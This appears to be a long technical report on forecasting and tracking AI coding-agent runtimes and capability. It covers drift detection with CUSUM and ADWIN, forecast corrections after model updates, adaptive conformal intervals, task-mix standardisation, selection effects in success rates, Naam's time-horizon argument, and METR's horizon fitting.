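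These results don't quite show how well the predictor forecasts later models. The researchers held out each of the six models in turn, so the predictor sometimes learned from newer models and forecast an older one. An operator facing an upgrade would want a test that trains the predictor on older models and forecasts newer ones. The test should also measure minutes rather than tokens, because a provider can change a model's speed without changing how many tokens it uses.

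Ouyang and colleagues count a run that reaches a limit as ended. This works for forecasting a bill under the same limit, but the forecasts would be too low if the operator raised the limit. Acting on the forecasts can also cut more runs short. In a replay of old logs, stopping runs that looked likely to exceed their budget saved 21% of tokens compared with a fixed cap that let the same share of runs reach their end. An operator who did this with live runs would have to log the stopped runs as censored, or the next fit would underestimate how common long runs are.

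### Adding up small errors

Once the predictor is in use, the operator can compare each new run with its forecast. Let $T_t$ be the runtime of run $t$ and $m_t$ its predicted median, and define

$$r_t = \log_2 \frac{T_t}{m_t}$$

A value of $-1$ means the run took half as long as forecast, and $+1$ means twice as long. While the predictor is accurate, these values scatter around zero.

Suppose the predicted median is 20 minutes, the operator switches to a new model, and the true median falls to 8. The average of $r_t$ moves to $\log_2(8/20) = -1.32$. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1 on this scale (a factor of two), one 8-minute run is only weak evidence of a change, because the old model would have been at least that quick about one time in eleven. Several quick runs in a row are much stronger evidence.

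A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up this evidence. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a university lecture, traces it to a 1954 paper by Page. To detect a speed-up, the operator keeps a running total

$$D_t = \max(0,\; D_{t-1} - r_t - k), \qquad D_0 = 0$$

and raises an alarm when $D_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. The allowance $k$ comes off at every step, so the total drifts down towards zero as long as nothing has changed. The floor at zero stops a long quiet period from building up credit that would hide a later change. A second total, with $+r_t$ in place of $-r_t$, detects slow-downs.

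With an allowance of 0.5, a threshold of 4 and invented runtimes, the chart might develop like this. The new model starts at run 3.

| Run | Runtime | $r_t$ | $D_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 min | 0.38 | 0 |
| 2 | 17 min | −0.23 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 min | −1.74 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 15 min | −0.42 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 8 min | −1.32 | 1.97 |
| 6 | 5 min | −2.00 | 3.47 |
| 7 | 9 min | −1.15 | 4.13 |

The alarm comes at the fifth run of the new model. That's typical, because each run adds $1.32 - 0.5 = 0.82$ on average, and 4 divided by 0.82 is just under 5. Bourazas gives a more careful approximation, due to Siegmund, for the average number of runs before an alarm:

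$$\frac{e^{2\kappa b} - 2\kappa b - 1}{2\kappa^2}, \qquad b = h + 1.166$$

Here $\kappa$ is $k$ when nothing has changed, and $k$ minus the size of the shift when something has. In this case the formula gives about 5.5 runs.

The chart can also be used to estimate when the change happened and how large it was. The change probably began at the run after the last zero, which is run 3 in the table. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* estimates the size of the shift as $k + D_t/N$, where $N$ is the number of runs since that zero. For the table, this gives $0.5 + 4.13/5 = 1.33$, or a new median of 8 minutes.

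The estimate is less accurate if the total is already above zero when the change comes. In the textbook's example, the mean rose from 50 to 56.6, but the total had already been positive for six observations before the change, and those observations lowered the estimate to 55.2.

A chart that uses only the latest run would take longer to detect this change, about 21 runs if the operator raised an alarm whenever one run fell more than three standard deviations from the forecast. For very large changes, this single-run rule is slightly faster than a CUSUM. At a shift of three standard deviations, the textbook's tables give 2.0 runs for the single-run rule and 2.6 for a CUSUM with a threshold of 5. The textbook mentions that people often use both together for this reason.

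How quickly drift can be detected depends on how good the predictor is, because the shift, the allowance and the threshold are all measured in units of its scatter. In AgentTime, the agents' own forecasts scattered by a factor of about 3.3. With that much scatter, the same fall from 20 minutes to 8 would take about 13 runs to detect instead of five or six.

### What false alarms cost

With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 4, each total gives a false alarm about once in 338 runs. An operator using both totals gets one about every 169 runs, or roughly every other day at 100 runs a day. Raising the threshold to 5 lengthens the average gap between false alarms to about 465 runs and delays detection in the worked case by little more than one run. The higher threshold is worthwhile for an operator with many runs a day, but less so for one with three a day.

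These are averages, and many false alarms come sooner. In calculator notes from SigmaXL, a statistics software company, a chart averages 370 runs before a false alarm, but the median is 255.

When corrections are automatic, a false alarm can make good forecasts bad, rather than only waste a person's time. The estimated shift is always larger than $k$ because $D_t/N$ is positive, so with $k = 0.5$, the correction after a false alarm changes the forecasts by a factor of more than 1.4. An operator can avoid some of these errors by rerunning a few standard tasks before accepting the correction.

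Agent logs are also likely to produce more false alarms than the formulas predict. The formulas assume independent runs, but a user might send twenty similar jobs in an afternoon, all slow for the same reason. Bourazas shows that a chart designed to give one false alarm in 200 runs gives one every 38 runs when the correlation between neighbouring observations is 0.5. The usual remedy is to predict each error from the previous ones and chart what is left over. Averaging each batch of similar jobs into one observation would also help.

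According to the same lecture, the chart also raises an alarm after about 15 runs if the median stays the same but the scatter doubles. A new model that is only more erratic would therefore set it off, and shifting all the forecasts up or down would be the wrong response.

### Letting the data choose the window

The best allowance for a CUSUM is half the shift that the operator wants to detect, but operators often don't know the size of that shift in advance. ADWIN (adaptive windowing), presented in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007), avoids the choice. It keeps a window of recent data whose length depends on how fast the data are changing.

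The method adds each new value of $r_t$ to the window. It then splits the window at different points into an older and a newer part, and compares the averages of the two parts. If they differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the older part. Otherwise the window keeps growing. The window may hold hundreds of runs after a long stable period, but only a few after a sudden change.

Ordinary standard errors show roughly how Bifet and Gavaldà's method would handle the worked case. Suppose the window holds 95 runs of the old model. After five runs of the new one, the old and new averages differ by 1.32, which is 2.9 times the standard error of the difference. That would be convincing in a single comparison, but the method makes many comparisons after every run, so it needs a stricter threshold to keep false alarms rare. With a threshold of four standard errors, it would drop the old runs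 after ten or eleven new ones, about twice as late as the CUSUM. The method's actual threshold comes from a formal bound on false alarms, so the exact delay would be different.

ADWIN detects shifts of any size in either direction, and the average of the remaining window serves directly as the correction. *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023) notes that ADWIN accepts any numerical input, while many other detectors need an error rate between 0 and 1.

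That study also notes that error-based detectors need the true outcomes, which are often hard to get. Runtimes are easy to record, but only when a run ends. If an operator starts twenty runs on a new model at noon, every run finished by 12:10 took ten minutes or less, however slow the model is, so the log will look like a speed-up at first. It's safer to process runs in the order they started and to treat those still running as censored. A run that passes its predicted 90th percentile is evidence of a slow-down even before it finishes.

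Both methods have firm mathematical support and have been in general use for decades. However, Bourazas and the textbook chapter illustrate the CUSUM with simulated, bell-shaped data, and Bifet and Gavaldà wrote long before language-model agents existed. The delays above are therefore calculations, and data from real agent runs may be less regular.

### Correcting the forecasts

The simplest correction is to average the last $w$ values of $r_t$ and shift every forecast by that amount. If $w$ is 50, ten runs after the switch the window still holds 40 runs from the old model, so 80% of the bias remains.

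Exponential forgetting gives recent runs more weight instead of cutting off old ones. The correction $c_t$ is

$$c_t = \lambda\, c_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\, r_t$$

where $r_t$ uses the original, uncorrected forecast. Each run multiplies the remaining bias by $\lambda$, so after $n$ runs the share left is $\lambda^n$. With $\lambda = 0.9$, about 35% is left after ten runs. The forecast for a typical task is then 11 minutes, when it should be 8. A smaller $\lambda$ would catch up faster, but the correction would depend on fewer runs and would vary more by chance. The standard deviation of the correction settles at $\sqrt{(1-\lambda)/(1+\lambda)}$ times that of a single run.

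When the log records the model version, the operator can give each version its own offset. A new version has few runs, so their average needs some caution. *Partial pooling* moves it part of the way back towards the level of earlier versions:

$$\hat u_v = \frac{n_v}{n_v + \sigma^2/\tau^2}\;\bar r_v$$

Here $\bar r_v$ is the average of $r_t$ over the $n_v$ runs of version $v$, $\sigma$ is the scatter of single runs, and $\tau$ is how much versions typically differ. If past versions were all alike, $\tau$ is small and the formula makes a large change only after many runs. The medians of 6, 10 and 13 minutes in AgentTime suggest a $\tau$ of about 0.6, or a factor of 1.5, though this is a very rough figure from three agents in two harnesses.

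The operator could also throw out the old data and refit everything on the new runs. The table compares these corrections ten runs after the switch, with $\sigma = 1$ and $\tau = 0.6$. The random error is the typical amount by which chance variation in the logged runs moves the forecast.

| Correction | Average forecast (true median 8 min) | Random error |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting, $\lambda = 0.98$ | 16.9 min | 7% |
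| Window of 50 runs | 16.7 min | 10% |
| Forgetting, $\lambda = 0.9$ | 11.0 min | 17% |
| Version offset, partly pooled | 9.8 min | 19% |
| New runs only | 8.0 min | 25% |

Corrections that adapt faster have more random error. But the version offset's random error shrinks as runs accumulate, falling to 7% after 100 runs, while forgetting with $\lambda = 0.9$ stays at 17% because it keeps discarding useful data. The version offset is therefore usually the better choice for an announced release. It also needs no alarm, since the operator knows the date of the change.

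Refitting on new runs looks better in the table than it would be in practice, because the refit there only has to estimate a single median. A full refit must also relearn how runtime depends on task type, codebase and harness, and ten runs are too few for that. Ouyang and colleagues found that with 3 to 10 tasks from a new model, a predictor that also used other models' runs had smaller errors than one trained on those tasks alone. They were predicting token counts for single calls, but the result supports keeping the old data at first and refitting later.

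There is some evidence that differences between models are stable enough to correct with an offset. Bai and colleagues compared token use on 230 tasks that all eight models solved and 100 that all of them failed, and the models ranked in about the same order on both sets. But the size of the differences varied. GPT-5 used less than half a million extra tokens on the failed tasks, while Kimi-K2 used about two million. Kimi-K2 used far more tokens to begin with, so part of this gap would disappear on a logarithmic scale. If a gap remains, the predictor needs a separate offset for hard tasks.

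### Adjusting the prediction interval

These corrections move the centre of the forecast. An operator who promises that 90% of jobs will finish within a stated range also needs the right width for that range. *Conformal prediction* sets the width from the size of past errors. For a target miss rate $\alpha$ of 10%, it finds the error size that 90% of past runs did not exceed and extends the forecast by that amount on each side. The 90% coverage is guaranteed only if past and future runs are interchangeable, which stops being true as soon as the model changes.

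Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep the method but let the setting $\alpha_t$ change after every outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and $\gamma$ sets the step size. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by $0.9\gamma$ and widens the next interval. A hit raises $\alpha_t$ by $0.1\gamma$ and narrows the next interval slightly. One miss and nine hits cancel out, so $\alpha_t$ is stable when one outcome in ten is a miss.

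Whatever the data do, the share of misses over $n$ runs satisfies

$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{n\gamma}$$

This guarantee needs no assumption about how runtimes are distributed or how they drift, but it applies only to the long-run average. With the paper's step size of 0.005 and a start at $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, the right-hand side is still 0.18 after 1,000 runs, so the bound permits any miss rate up to 28%. After 10,000 runs it permits 8% to 12%. A larger step tightens the bound but makes the width fluctuate more. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) likewise describes the guarantee as weaker than the usual one, because it holds only on average over the stream.

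The bound also doesn't guarantee that the intervals are useful. In the worked case, the old 90% interval runs from 6.4 to 63 minutes. After the switch, 37% of runs fall outside it, nearly all because they finish too early. Suppose nobody corrects the median and the past errors all come from the old model. The rule then has to lower $\alpha_t$ from 0.1 to about 0.009 to bring misses back to 10%, but the first ten runs lower it by only about 0.014. Once $\alpha_t$ is low enough, the interval runs from 3 minutes to 2 hours, whereas an interval centred on the new median would run only from 2.6 to 25 minutes. The rule even allows infinitely wide intervals, which never miss. It's therefore best used on top of a correction to the median.

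Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 share prices, refitting their forecasts on the past 1,250 trading days. They plotted four shares where a fixed setting clearly failed, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version kept coverage close to 90% on all 12, measured over stretches of 500 days. This is good evidence for data that arrive one at a time, with each outcome known before the next forecast. But agents often run in parallel and for hours, so an operator may have to issue many forecasts before learning whether the earlier ones missed. Also, if a run is stopped inside its interval, nobody knows whether the forecast would have missed.

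### Silent updates and rare long tasks

The version offset is the best remedy for an announced release but the worst when a model changes under the same name. If 1,000 runs already carry the label when the model changes, the average absorbs only 1% of the shift over the next ten runs. Forgetting with $\lambda = 0.9$ absorbs 65% over the same ten runs, because it gives older runs less weight whatever their label.

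An operator can treat a CUSUM alarm as an unannounced version change. The new offset applies from the estimated date of the change, and earlier runs stay in the log under the old version label. An alarm doesn't prove that the model changed, though. The provider may have changed its hardware, or users may have started sending a kind of task that the predictor always got wrong.

Running a few fixed tasks every day helps to separate these explanations, because the mix of tasks never changes. Results also vary less between repeats of one task. In Bai and colleagues' data, the twofold gap in tokens between the best and worst of four runs implies a standard deviation of about 0.5, half the value in the worked case. If runtimes vary as tokens do, the change from 20 minutes to 8 would show up within about three runs. Logging tokens as well as minutes helps too, because if only the minutes change,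 the cause is probably the speed of the service or the tools rather than how the model does the task.

Requesting a dated version of a model, where the provider offers one, avoids part of the problem. The model stays the same, but the provider can still change how fast it runs. Ouyang and colleagues requested a dated version of GPT-5.4.

Drift is harder to correct for rare long jobs because they supply few outcomes. Suppose 2% of jobs take more than two hours. Forgetting with $\lambda = 0.9$ has an effective memory of about 19 runs, which will usually contain no long job. If a new model is quicker on short jobs and slower on long ones, the short jobs will lower the forecasts for long jobs when those forecasts should rise. A separate offset for long jobs avoids that, but collecting ten long jobs takes about 500 runs, and by then the model may have changed again.

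A single extreme run can also distort the forecasts for other jobs. With $\lambda = 0.9$, a job that takes 30 times as long as forecast adds 0.49 to the correction, which lengthens the next forecasts by a factor of 1.4. Capping the size of $r_t$ or using the median of a window instead of the mean prevents this, but either will also slow the response if the extreme runs become typical.

Adaptive intervals can hide the problem completely. If every long job falls outside its interval, the overall miss rate rises by only 2 percentage points, and the adaptive rule offsets this by missing slightly fewer short jobs. The operator would see 90% coverage but have no reliable forecast for the long jobs, which are the most expensive, so their coverage must be measured separately.

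Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a predictor trained on shorter tasks also works on longer ones, and the result was encouraging. They sorted the SWE-bench Verified tasks into five bands by the number of model calls, trained on the four shorter bands and tested on the longest. The errors were at most 7.8% larger than with a random split of the tasks. But all the tasks came from one benchmark, where the median GPT-5.4 run took about two minutes, and the models were the same in training and testing. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a predictor would work for overnight jobs on a newly released model.

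## Separating changes in use from changes in models

Most published figures on AI use average together all the tasks people requested in a given month, whereas a predictor that treats each kind of task separately does not. If users move to longer tasks as the models improve, the average runtime can rise even while the agent gets faster at every kind of task.

Suppose that in January 80% of an agent's tasks are short and take 5 minutes, and 20% are long and take 60 minutes. The average runtime is $0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 60 = 16$ minutes. By June, a new model takes only 3 minutes for short tasks and 30 for long ones, but users have raised the share of long tasks to 60%. The average is now $0.4 \times 3 + 0.6 \times 30 = 19.2$ minutes, 20% higher than in January. With January's mix of tasks, the new model's average would have been $0.8 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 30 = 8.4$ minutes, 48% lower than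 in January.

An operator who saw only the 20% rise might go back to the old model, which would average 38 minutes on June's tasks.

### Holding the mix fixed

The remedy is *standardisation*, which demographers use to compare death rates between countries with younger and older populations. The operator sorts tasks into kinds, averages the runtime within each kind, and combines the averages with the same weights at both dates. Let $w_k$ be the share of tasks of kind $k$ and $T_k$ their average runtime. Either month can supply the weights:

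$$R_{\text{old mix}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k^{\text{Jan}}\, T_k^{\text{Jun}}}{\sum_k w_k^{\text{Jan}}\, T_k^{\text{Jan}}} = \frac{8.4}{16} \approx 0.53, \qquad R_{\text{new mix}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k^{\text{Jun}}\, T_k^{\text{Jun}}}{\sum_k w_k^{\text{Jun}}\, T_k^{\text{Jan}}} = \frac{19.2}{38} \approx 0.51$$

The old-mix ratio shows how much faster the new model does the tasks users sent in January, and the new-mix ratio shows the same for the tasks they sent in June. The two nearly agree here, but they can differ. If the new model took 2 minutes instead of 5 on short tasks but 66 instead of 60 on long ones, runtime would fall by 7.5% on January's mix and rise by 6% on June's. An operator who reported only one ratio could call the model faster or slower by choosing the month, so both belong in the report.

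Ratios are also safer than minutes, because a split in minutes depends on whether the model or the mix changes first. The average rose by 3.2 minutes between January and June. If the model changes first, the faster model accounts for a fall of 7.6 minutes and the new mix for a rise of 10.8. If the mix changes first, the split is equally correct, but the fall is 18.8 minutes and the rise is 22.

To standardise a median or a 90th percentile, the operator can reweight individual runs. Each short run from June gets a weight of $0.8/0.4 = 2$ and each long run a weight of $0.2/0.6 = 1/3$, which restores January's mix. A hundred June runs weighted this way give only about as much precision as 60 unweighted ones.

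The kinds of task must be defined only by what the operator knows before the run, such as the type of request, the size of the codebase or the estimated human time. If "short" meant that the agent finished within ten minutes, a faster model would turn long tasks into short ones, and the comparison would miss much of the improvement. If a language model sorts the tasks, the operator should use the same version for both months, because otherwise some of the apparent change in mix could come from the labelling.

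Even with good labels, June's long tasks may be harder than January's because users have become more ambitious. The operator can check by rerunning a fixed set of real tasks on each new model, with the same harness and effort setting. Suppose that from January to June, the time long tasks take falls from 60 minutes to 20 in the fixed set, but only from 60 to 30 in daily use. Then June's long tasks probably take the same agent about 1.5 times as long as January's.

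The fixed set can be fairly small. If repeated runs of one task have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the base-2 log scale, as the token counts in the previous section suggest, running 30 tasks once on each model measures the models' relative speed to within about 9%. The error will be larger if the new model's advantage varies from task to task. A fixed set also becomes less representative over time, since users eventually stop sending such tasks.

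### When a new kind of task has no earlier counterpart

Standardisation needs a runtime for every kind of task at both dates. Suppose that 10% of June's requests are a new kind of job, such as rewriting a whole program in another language, which takes three hours. The other 90% keep their earlier proportions. The old-mix comparison leaves out the new jobs because they had no weight in January, and the new-mix comparison is impossible because there is no January runtime for them.

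Leaving out the new jobs excludes 10% of the tasks but about half of the agent's time. June's average is now $0.36 \times 3 + 0.54 \times 30 + 0.10 \times 180 \approx 35$ minutes, and the new jobs account for 18 of them. A comparison limited to the familiar kinds should report both the share of tasks it covers (90%) and the share of the agent's time (about half).

If the old model is still available, the operator can run it on a few of the new jobs. The new-mix ratio is 0.50 if the old model would have taken six hours, and 0.68 if it would have taken three. But the old model may not be able to do the job at all, and counting a run where it gives up after four minutes would make it look very fast. Counting only successful runs is also misleading, because the old model will succeed mainly on the easiest jobs. If the old model fails on some jobs, the operator should report success rates first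 and compare runtimes only on tasks that both models completed.

### How use has changed

OpenAI's September 2026 report sorted the text generated by its own researchers' coding agents into kinds of work. In January, most of the text was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every kind had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the total. OpenAI also says that its researchers now delegate longer and higher-level tasks more often.

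Use grew far faster than any plausible gain in ability. Simon Willison described a chart in which the median researcher's daily spending was near zero in February, about $150 in June and about $600 in late August. OpenAI's November report gives $2,400 for October, at list prices.

Agents' total runtime also rose. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May. That's about 46 hours a day, or nearly two agents running around the clock. But this increase doesn't show that single tasks take longer. Researchers could have started 11 times as many runs of the same length, or four times as many that each lasted 2.75 times as long. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that by mid-October, more than a tenth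 of the researchers were running at least 16 agents at once.

Some agents start subagents to handle parts of their work. Four subagents working in parallel for 15 minutes use an hour of agent time, but the user waits only 15 minutes. To track runtime, an operator therefore has to log each request's start and end times as well as the total agent time.

Success rates also have a selection problem, because they cover only the tasks that people chose to delegate. Suppose researchers have 100 tasks. In spring, they delegate the 20 they trust agents with, and 16 succeed, a rate of 80%. By autumn the agents are better, so the researchers delegate 60, and 42 succeed, a rate of 70%. The success rate has dropped, although agents now complete 42 of the 100 tasks instead of 16. The rate can also rise without the agents improving, if researchers learn which requests tend to fail and stop making them.

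Anthropic publishes a measure that is less affected by changes in which tasks people delegate. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), it tracks the share of all Anthropic's AI research and development work that its model Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Being choosier about what to delegate wouldn't raise the share, because the denominator includes work that nobody delegated. However, the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings, and Anthropic's work may have shifted towards tasks that suit agents.

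### Developers who don't want to work without AI

A randomised trial should avoid the selection problem, because chance decides who uses AI for which task. METR's trial with experienced open-source developers found that AI models from early 2025 slowed them down. In February 2026, METR published an update on a follow-up study. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), newer models seem to speed developers up materially, but the method has become unreliable.

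Developers choose whether to take part and which tasks to submit before random assignment. Some declined to take part because they expected AI to speed up their work and didn't want to risk having to work without it. Others took part but withheld tasks they expected it to speed up. Random assignment still gives a fair comparison for the remaining tasks, but those tasks no longer represent the developers' work.

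In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten tasks. Five are routine and take 3 hours by hand or 1 hour 30 minutes with AI. The other five are tricky and take 1 hour with or without AI. Across all ten, AI cuts the average time from 2 hours to 1 hour 15 minutes, a saving of 38%. If the developer keeps four of the routine tasks out of the trial, AI cuts the average for the remaining six from 1 hour 20 minutes to 1 hour 5 minutes, and the measured saving is only 19%.

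Withholding tasks therefore halved the measured benefit and lowered the average human time by a third, from 2 hours to 1 hour 20 minutes. This is why METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the one in its raw data. The direction of the error in human time is less certain. The average fell here because the routine tasks were long, and it would have risen if they had been short.

METR calculates its time horizons using human times from separate timed sessions, not from this trial, but the same reluctance could affect those times. If skilled people increasingly refuse to do some kinds of work without AI, the people still willing to be timed may not be typical.

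METR also found a problem with timing each task separately, because many developers now give several tasks to agents at once. Suppose a developer uses agents to work on three tasks at the same time and finishes them all after an hour, when each would take 40 minutes by hand. The developer has done two hours' work in one hour, but a timer on each task would show 60 minutes, which is 50% longer than doing it by hand.

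METR is changing the study and exploring alternatives, such as automated analysis of transcripts of agents' work. Transcripts come from ordinary use, so collecting them doesn't require developers to give up AI. But they exist only for tasks people handed to agents, and someone has to estimate how long each task would have taken by hand.

### Naam's argument from OpenAI's research tasks

In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026), the futurist Ramez Naam argued that agents do far worse on real research work than tests suggest. OpenAI's agents succeeded without human help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their 80% horizon was roughly 15 minutes, and July's results were similar to the January–July average.

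For comparison, METR had measured an 80% time horizon of about 3 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It had no such figures for OpenAI's newest models, so Naam extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Naam used the rule of thumb that the time horizon doubles with every five-point increase in the index, and estimated about 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

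In November, Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* used newer data to put the gap between such extrapolations and real work at 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. Naam added that OpenAI's 80% horizon had grown far more slowly from June to October than the test trend would predict. Google has published figures for only one period, so its growth can't be measured. The argument matters because people use the test trend to judge how soon AI could take over AI research. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* lists the argument first among Naam's reasons for doubting that such a takeover will soon lead to runaway progress.

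The 86% comes from a chart in OpenAI's September report, and the 15-minute horizon appears to be Naam's own estimate from the same chart. According to the report's text, success rates "generally increased" from January to July across several ranges of task length. That is consistent with a flat 80% horizon if most of the improvement came on longer tasks.

The November report does give numbers. Besides the rise from 23% to 46% between March and October on tasks of two to four hours, unaided success rose from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. One can turn these into rough horizons with the kind of curve that METR uses, where $p$ is the success rate and $t$ the human time:

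$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\,\log_2 t$$

The two rates for a month determine $a$ and $b$ when each band is placed at its midpoint on the log scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours). The table also shows the results if one request in ten was impossible and the horizon is calculated only from the rest.

| Horizon | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 min | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |
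| 50%, a tenth of requests impossible | 1 hour | 3 hours | 4.4 months |
| 80%, a tenth of requests impossible | 15 min | 26 min | 9 months |

The same data give slow growth at 80% success and fast growth at 50%. The doubling time at 50% is about five months, shorter than the seven months Kwa and colleagues found on tests for 2019 to 2025. The odds of success rose more on longer tasks, which flattened the curve and lowered $b$ from 0.69 to 0.46.

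These figures are rough because each curve is based on two points, and the 80% values are far below the two-hour length of the shortest tasks in the data. They agree fairly well with what Naam reports, since the March curve gives about 87% success on tasks of seven or eight minutes. His October figure is also 16 minutes, but only after he adjusted it upward, so that match is partly luck.

An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to small errors in the success rate. On the October curve, an error of five percentage points changes it by a factor of about 1.7, compared with 1.35 for the 50% horizon. Naam's claim of slow growth may be right for work that has to be reliable, but it doesn't show that agents' success on real tasks grew slowly in general.

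### Harder tasks, stricter scoring or flattering tests

One possible reason for the slow growth at 80% is that researchers gave better agents harder work. Sorting tasks by how long they take humans removes much of this effect, since more eight-hour tasks can't lower the success rate on 15-minute ones, though tasks in the same band can still become harder. But Infobae and The Rundown AI both read OpenAI's caution about changed delegation to mean that the change may have raised the success rate. If it did, even the five-month doubling time could overstate the growth.

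Differences between kinds of work give some evidence on this. Technical help and monitoring, which grew notably between January and August, are what agents do best. Agents succeeded on 79% of monitoring jobs and 72% of technical questions, but on only 29% of jobs building the environments that train and test models and 25% of work on code that serves models. Success rates differ less across broader categories. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

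A shift towards easier kinds of work would have raised the overall success rate even if the models hadn't improved. If the mix went from all serving code to 39% monitoring and the rest serving code, the rate would rise from 25% to 46%. This is an extreme case, and the success rates for each kind of work include tasks outside the two-to-four-hour range. Growth in tokens also doesn't show how each kind's share of tasks changed. Still, this evidence suggests a shift towards easier work rather than harder.

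A shift toward shorter tasks within the two-to-four-hour band would not be enough to explain why the success rate doubled to 46%. On the March curve, agents succeed on 17% of four-hour tasks and 30% of two-hour tasks, so even if every task in the band had gone from four hours to two, the rate would have reached only 30%.

The criterion for success differs from that of METR's tests, in which agents work alone. At OpenAI, another AI agent judged the outcomes, and the published success rates exclude outcomes it was uncertain about. If a fifth of outcomes were uncertain, a published rate of 46% would mean that between 37% and 57% of all tasks succeeded, depending on how the uncertain ones turned out. TechRadar also reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that need substantial correction. If the judging agent missed some of these mistakes, the published rates would be too high.

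Human help biases the estimate in the other direction. OpenAI found that researchers intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Naam does not count these as successes, which is appropriate for comparison with tests where agents get no help. But a researcher may step in to save time, or because the request has changed, before it is clear whether the agent would have succeeded alone. These runs resemble the censored runs in a runtime log, and counting them all as failures makes the horizon too short. If half the successes had help, the true unaided rate could be up to twice the published one.

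A larger part of the gap may come from how METR and OpenAI measure human time. METR times people who are new to a project, and they can take 5 to 18 times longer than its maintainers. OpenAI estimates how long a human would need. If those estimates describe a researcher who already knows the code, a 16-minute OpenAI task could correspond to a METR task of 80 minutes to nearly five hours, and Naam's 33-fold gap would shrink to between 2-fold and 7-fold. Naam allows for a factor of up to ten for this difference but argues that the gap is larger.

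Naam's test figure is also uncertain. A test horizon 33 times as long as 16 minutes would be almost nine hours, which nobody had measured. METR measured three hours for Mythos Preview, which would reduce the gap to 11 times, but that compares one company's model with another company's work. Naam concedes that the two kinds of task aren't directly comparable.

Tests probably overstate what agents can do in a workplace. Lee explains that tests use self-contained tasks with clear goals, while real tasks often depend on other people and have goals that change. Without help, agents at OpenAI failed roughly one in seven requests that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and Google's similar horizon makes it less likely that OpenAI's scoring alone explains the result. But the 33-fold gap isn't a good estimate of how much the tests overstate, because different definitions of human time could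 explain most of it.

Growth is easier to check than the size of the gap, because a constant difference in human time doesn't affect the doubling time. OpenAI could run October's agents on a sample of March's requests and score them the same way. That would require the codebase as it stood in March and, for many tasks, someone to answer the agent's questions as the researcher did then. The sample would therefore favour self-contained requests, which are most like the tests.

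## Re-estimating a model's time horizon

The estimate of a model's time horizon can change even when the model doesn't. Lee quotes METR's Joel Becker recalling an estimate of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. On 3 March METR corrected its curve fitting, and the estimate fell to 11 hours 59 minutes. Other defensible ways of analysing the same runs give between 5 and 8 hours. To recognise this kind of measurement drift, one has to know how METR turns people's working times and an agent's successes into a single number.

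### From runs to a horizon

METR first assigns each task a human completion time. When several people have completed a task, it uses the geometric mean of their times, so times of 2 and 8 hours give 4 hours rather than 5. Kwa and colleagues found that this mean predicts AI success better than the ordinary average, because people's times on a task roughly follow a bell curve on a log scale. When nobody has completed the task under timed conditions, as is usual for long tasks, a researcher estimates the time. METR (2026) says that it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its current suite.

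The model then attempts each task several times. The original study used about eight runs per task, and METR's tracker page now lists six. A scoring program marks each run as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, the pass mark is roughly what the human testers achieved. METR also searches the runs for cheating, and several people review the suspicious ones.

Next, METR fits the kind of logistic curve used above for OpenAI's research tasks. Written in terms of the 50% horizon $h$, the probability of success on a task of human time $t$ is

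$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The slope $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With $h = 12$ hours and $\beta = 0.6$, the curve gives 98% success on one-minute tasks, 82% on one-hour tasks and 37% on 30-hour tasks. (With base-2 logarithms, as before, this slope would be 0.42.)

Solving for $t$ gives the horizon at any success rate $p$:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

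For $p = 0.8$ the bracket is $\tfrac14$, and the 80% horizon is $12 \times (1/4)^{1/0.6} = 1.19$ hours, or about 71 minutes. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 are close to these. With a slope of 1, the same 12-hour 50% horizon would give an 80% horizon of three hours.

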